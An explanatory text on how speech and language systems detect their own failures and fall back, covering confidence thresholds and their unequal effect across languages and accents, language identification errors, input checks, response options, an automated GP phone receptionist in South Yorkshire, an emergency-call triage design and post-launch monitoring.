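Some people will speak or write in ways a system cannot process, however much a team improves it. The system then has to detect the problem and fall back on something else. Detection is harder, because a speech recogniser's transcript usually looks plausible even when it is wrong.

### Confidence scores

Most recognisers and classifiers can attach a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, to each output. The developer sets a threshold, and the system acts automatically on outputs that score at or above it and uses a fallback for the rest.

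In their emergency-call design, Galbraith and colleagues score a whole utterance by averaging the log probabilities of its *N* tokens:

confidence = exp( (1/*N*) × Σ log P(token) )

An average confidence score can be high even when the recogniser is unsure of the most important word. Suppose a caller's report has 20 tokens. The recogniser gives 19 of them a probability of 0.98, but gives one token in the street name only 0.1. The score is 0.87, well above the design's threshold of 0.7, and the ambulance may go to the wrong street.

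Scores for single words avoid this problem but are not very accurate. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, low scores flagged between 36% and 64% of the wrong words, and only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. These figures overstate how well the scores would work in practice, because the researchers used the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody knows in advance. They also left out 7,489 words that the recognisers had omitted, since a word that is not in the transcript has no score. Most errors caused by whispering and background conversation are omitted words, so word scores are least useful for those recordings.

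Flagging doubtful words did not help people much either. When 36 people corrected German transcripts while listening, they removed 47% of the errors without flags and 48% with them. They could not replay the audio, which may have made the flags less useful.

### What one threshold does to different groups

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 written requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. The models chose from 59 intents, with a confidence threshold of 0.9. The table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-6-luna per 1,000 requests.

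| Language | Handled automatically | Wrong among those | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 590 | 30 | 410 |
| Swahili | 360 | under 30 | 640 |
| Javanese | 270 | 22 | 730 |

Nearly three-quarters of the Javanese requests went to a person. A team that checked only the errors among the requests the system kept would miss this, and might be satisfied with rates of 5% for English and 8% for Javanese. Javanese speakers may get better service than English speakers if someone answers at once, but they get much worse service if the queue takes an hour.

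Many of the requests passed on did not need a person. The share that the model got right but still passed on is

accuracy − share kept × (1 − error among those kept)

For English this is 0.78 − 0.59 × 0.949 = 0.22, or 22% of all requests. For Swahili it is 32%.

Lower accuracy in the other languages explains only part of the difference. Even when a model chose the right intent in both languages, it kept the English version more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points across the three models. When native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests and people translated them into English, the models still kept the English versions more often, by 25.0 to 33.4 points, so translation alone does not explain the difference.

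One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language, which Yao and colleagues did by fitting each threshold to give a 5% error rate. On new requests, gpt-6-luna then kept 57.8% of English requests and an average of 40.5% in the other languages. The error rate on new requests exceeded 5% about half the time, so a team should set its target below the highest error rate it can accept. Translating every request into English first nearly closed the gap between languages at the 0.9 threshold, but English stayed ahead when every language had to meet the 5% target.

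### When honest scores are not enough

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding what to pass on. For example, a model that is right 30% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

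The usual measure of that separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

Grimbly then found that a model could answer 7.6% of questions in the African languages without exceeding its English error rate. The share would have been 50.8% if the scores had ranked the same answers perfectly. Recalibrating the scores cut the average calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share stayed about the same, at 7.5%, because recalibration changes the scores without changing how they rank the answers.

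The confidence scores may be weaker in the African languages because the questions are harder for the models there, not because of the language itself. On the hardest English questions, the models' confidence ranked answers about as badly. A team that relies on a threshold has the same problem whatever the cause. The models have at most 32 billion parameters, though, and the commercial models in Yao and colleagues' test did much better.

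Scores are not always less well calibrated for less common varieties. Two studies tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each of a fixed set of options. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found a calibration error of 0.063 in a single test of 266 Indian English items, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks. This was contrary to its hypothesis that calibration would be worse on Indian English. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) found that Jev was no worse calibrated on Indonesian regional languages than on standard Indonesian, but that its scores separated right from wrong answers less well. Passing on the same number of doubtful cases therefore removed fewer errors in the regional languages.

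A threshold can also widen the gap in accuracy between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports results on five image and text tasks. In one, when the model left half of all cases unanswered, accuracy on the rest rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In another, identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model left more cases unanswered, because it was often confident and wrong about that group. With models trained using group DRO, which had similar accuracy across groups before a threshold was applied, the threshold helped every group. A team should therefore improve results for the worst-served group before relying on a threshold to protect it.

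These studies used text and images, so they don't show how much a speech recogniser's confidence varies by accent. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that confidence varies with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance. A team can measure the effect of accent by counting, in its own test recordings, how many utterances from each accent group fall below the confidence threshold and how many errors remain above it.

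### Identifying the language or dialect

A system can also check which language or dialect it has received and send unsupported ones elsewhere. But language identification software can mistake accented speech for a different language. In *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a Meta model, which distinguishes 4,017 languages, on three collections of English spoken by people with other first languages. It recognised 93% of the clips as English in one collection, 57% in another and 14% in the third, which had Indian speakers. Most of the wrong answers were the speaker's first language or one related to it.

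The researchers found a partial remedy that needs no accented recordings. They compared the model's internal numbers for native English with those for native speech in the other languages, then removed the direction that best separated the two. Across five versions of the model, this raised the share of Indian speakers' clips recognised as English by 51 to 71 percentage points and hardly changed the results for native speech.

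Text has the same problem. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), a popular language identification program labelled 13.2% of tweets associated with African-American English as not English, compared with 7.6% of those associated with white speakers. Most of the tweets labelled as not English were English. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) reports that the program classified two example messages as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. The program is old, but any filter of this kind can remove a dialect before the main system receives it, and the loss will not appear in the main system's error rate.

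A surgery that used such software to route calls might put a Polish patient through to a Polish interpreter even though the patient was speaking English. Letting callers choose, as with "press 2 for Polish", avoids this mistake and adds a few seconds to the call.

### Checking the quality of the input

An audio check measures loudness, distortion or background noise before recognition starts. A common cut-off is a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) dropped all recordings below it. That may suit a study meant to isolate other causes of error, but it is a poor rule for a product. The larger Qwen3-ASR model transcribed read speech well even at 0 dB, so the check would turn away callers the model could serve. The check could also accept calls that will fail, because if the software counts every voice as speech, it will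 overestimate the signal-to-noise ratio in a crowded waiting room.

Quality checks can also reject too many inputs when a system is used outside the laboratory. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) followed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and Google software checked the photographs for damage to the retina. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs because their quality was too low. Good photographs were difficult to take because most clinics had no room that could be properly darkened.

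The check made sense because a blurred photograph can hide disease. But patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. A team should therefore measure how many inputs its check rejects in the rooms and on the devices people will use, and find out what happens to the people whose inputs are rejected.

### Monitors for unusual inputs

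Safety engineers combine several checks to detect inputs outside a system's operational design domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three on software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft:

- One compared the aircraft's position and angle with the permitted range.
- One compared the picture's brightness, colour and detail with the training pictures.
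- One looked for unusual values inside the model after it had processed the picture.

The software made mistakes on 20.2% of 2,212 test pictures. Together the monitors caught about half of these mistakes. They also rejected pictures that the software had read correctly, amounting to 31.1% of all the test pictures, so about three in four rejections were unnecessary. The researchers consider this too many for a safety-critical system.

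A speech product could have the same three checks: whether the caller is on a supported line and in a supported language, whether the audio resembles the training recordings, and whether the recogniser's internal values look normal. Comparing the audio with training recordings poses the greatest risk to fairness, because it may lead the monitor to reject speakers with rare accents even when the recogniser transcribes them well.

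### Choosing a response

Once the system has detected a problem, it has several possible responses.

| Response | Works best for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | A passing noise or a slip of the tongue | The same accent causes the same error |
| Confirm | Names, dates and amounts that are probably right | A tired caller agrees to a mistake |
| Offer typing or another language | People who can use the alternative easily | It excludes people without a smartphone or good literacy |
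| Pass to a person | Repeated failure, distress or serious consequences | A long queue |
| Decline | Tasks the system cannot do safely | The user has nowhere else to go |

The cause of the failure should determine the response. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) collected 3,030 utterances that a smartwatch health assistant could not handle. Some needed a clarifying question and others an explanation of what the assistant can do. Asking users to rephrase would not help those who want a service the product lacks.

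Asking again works better if the system asks only for the part it missed. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) trained a program to find the parts of a noisy transcript that a cleaner recording would correct. The program then asks about those parts, for example, "I didn't catch what you said between 'book' and 'Tuesday'. Could you repeat it?" On recordings of meetings, this method removed 16% of the word errors when the reply was the speaker's own words recorded by a close microphone, and 23% when it was a synthetic voice.

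Those gains required many interruptions. The researchers count each interruption as 1 and each repeated word as 0.05, and the results above required a total of about 6 per minute. That could mean five interruptions and 20 repeated words every minute, which few callers would tolerate. The replies were also simulated. The method assumes that a clearer recording will fix the error, which is often untrue for an accent. The researchers warn that people with less common accents may be interrupted more often, but did not measure this.

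Users already try to fix most errors themselves. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study in people's homes, users tried to recover from 65% of 632 errors, while the assistant tried to recover from fewer than 5%.

When a phone system cannot understand a caller, a reasonable rule is for it to ask once more in an easier form, then pass the caller to a person. If an open question fails, the system can ask a yes-or-no question or let the caller enter a date of birth on the keypad, which works with any accent. The person who takes over should get the recording and any details the system has collected, so the caller does not have to start again.

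### The South Yorkshire receptionist

Some doctors' surgeries in South Yorkshire use an automated telephone receptionist, often called Emma. It answers every call immediately, asks why the patient is ringing and sends a written request to the surgery. A member of staff reads the request and decides what happens next.

The most common complaint to Healthwatch Doncaster, the local patients' watchdog, was that the system could not understand the Yorkshire accent. At one surgery it could not take down a patient's postcode. When it failed, it asked callers to spell words, sometimes in the phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). Spelling has a safety purpose, because a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug, but most people cannot spell their medicines and do not know the phonetic alphabet. Callers with the strongest local accents or with names that are uncommon in English were the most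 likely to have to spell words.

One surgery brought in the phone system because it could not recruit or keep receptionists. Patients who could not use it queued outside before eight in the morning and took the same-day appointments, so none were left for those who had waited on the phone. Patients blamed the receptionists, and aggression towards them rose sharply. The surgery then stopped taking same-day bookings in person, which removed the only route that had worked for people who could not use the system. It has since switched the system off, as has a surgery in Sheffield.

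Other surgeries kept the system. One adopted it because patients' main complaint was that they could not get through by phone, and it is working well there. A surgery in Barnsley has used one longer than any other surgery Healthwatch found. Staff morale collapsed at first and the manager wanted to stop, but six months later she said she would do it again.

Much of what patients disliked was a setting that the surgery could change:

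- how many times a caller has to ask before reaching a person
- which words, such as "reception", transfer the call at once
- what happens when a caller has no smartphone or internet
- which phone numbers always go straight to staff

Many surgeries did not know they could change these settings. Hardly any patients knew about the list of numbers, and some surgeries accepted requests to join it only by email or online form. Healthwatch concluded that the system worked well where a member of staff regularly reviewed its mistakes and had them corrected, work that Healthwatch describes as realistically a full-time job.

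Callers to the system do not have to queue, and many, especially younger patients, prefer it to speaking to a receptionist. It can also hold conversations in other languages and give the doctor an account in English, which could be better than relying on a relative to interpret, though at one surgery nobody knew whether any patient had used this feature. Two surgeries said the system cost as much as a receptionist or more, and neither had removed a reception post.

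Healthwatch acknowledges that people tend to contact it when something has gone wrong, so the complaints are not a representative sample. More than one person at more than one surgery reported each problem it lists, but Healthwatch did not measure error rates. Its explanation for why some surgeries succeeded is plausible, but those surgeries may also have had different patients. The evidence shows that these failures happen and that settings affect them, but not how common they are.

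### A design for emergency calls

TRIDENT, the design by Galbraith and colleagues for Caribbean emergency services, uses low confidence to help decide whom a dispatcher should speak to first. It is meant for disasters such as hurricanes, when callers have to wait. A caller describes the emergency to a recording, and the system takes 45 to 60 seconds to assess three things:

1. whether the recogniser's confidence reaches 0.7
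2. how urgent the words are, on a scale from 0 to 100
3. how distressed the voice sounds, judged from its pitch, loudness and steadiness

In one design for emergency calls, a call goes to the front of the queue when the system has low confidence in its transcription and the caller is highly distressed. The dispatcher then listens to the recording, because stress may have shifted the caller's speech towards creole. A calm caller whose words are urgent also moves up. For example, "Pickney dem trap inna di fire" (children are trapped in the fire) gets an urgency score of 80. The dispatcher still makes the medical decisions.

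The design can fail a calm caller with a strong accent who reports a heart attack. If the recogniser garbles the words, all three scores may be low, and the call then joins the ordinary queue, marked for a check on audio quality. It would be safer to have a person listen promptly to every call with low confidence, although in a disaster there may be too few people to do so.

Galbraith and colleagues have proposed TRIDENT but not shown that it works. They draw on earlier research and evaluations of separate parts. They have not tested the whole system on real emergency calls, compared its priorities with those of experienced dispatchers, or properly tuned the thresholds. There is also reason for caution about the distress score, because in earlier work they cite, software that recognised emotions with 63% accuracy on a standard dataset reached only 45.6% on real emergency calls.

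### Monitoring after launch

One patient in South Yorkshire rang the surgery in serious pain. The system kept repeating itself, then told her to go to the emergency department. She hung up in tears, but the surgery counted the call as answered in its figures.

A more useful record classifies each call as a right result, a wrong result, a transfer to a person, or a caller who gave up. Suppose a line takes 1,000 calls, and 640 end with the right result, 30 with a wrong one, 210 with a transfer and 120 with the caller hanging up. A report that counts answered calls would show 100%, although the system gave the right result in 64%. To separate right results from wrong ones, staff need to check a random sample of calls, including some with high confidence, because checking only the calls the system flagged would miss its high-confidence mistakes.

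Some people hang up for reasons unrelated to the system, such as a ringing doorbell, so the team should compare the hang-up rate with that of the old phone line. It can also check whether someone called again from the same number that day and whether the queue at the front desk has grown. Patients who change surgery no longer appear in the call records or the complaints, so a surgery should ask patients who leave for their reasons.

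The team should calculate these rates for each group, but not react to every weekly change. With 50 calls a week from one group and a transfer rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. For small groups, the team should use monthly or quarterly figures and have someone read individual complaints as they arrive.

New words need their own routine. Before patients start asking for a new doctor, the surgery can add the doctor's name to the recogniser's word list and test it in several accents. Staff can collect other new words, such as medicines and local slang, from their corrections to transcripts.

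The team should retest the threshold as well as the accents after every model update. In Kuhn and colleagues' comparison, the best average threshold ranged from 0.55 for one recogniser to 0.94 for another, so a threshold set for one model may pass on almost everything, or almost nothing, with the next. Some suppliers change a model without changing its name. Yao and colleagues note that the name gpt-6-luna has no version number. Running a fixed set of test recordings every week can reveal such a change.

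### Recording how people speak

To compare groups, a team needs to know who belongs to each, which is sensitive information. A label such as "AAE" or "Polish accent" can reveal someone's ethnic origin, which data protection law in the EU and the UK treats as a special category with extra safeguards. A note that someone's speech is slurred can reveal an illness. Software that classifies a caller's dialect or accent from their voice would create such a record without anyone asking the caller, and would often be wrong.

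A panel of volunteers avoids much of this. People from each group describe their own speech, agree to how the team will use the recordings and make test calls every month. The team can then track error rates by variety without labelling ordinary callers. Volunteers may be more patient than other users, so the panel cannot show how many people give up. An optional question in a post-call survey can help with that, if the team stores only totals and does not publish figures for very small groups. If a village has three Polish speakers, a figure for "Polish speakers" may identify them.

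For everyday service, the system often needs to know only what a person wants. For example, it can send calls from a list of phone numbers straight to staff without recording why each number is on the list.
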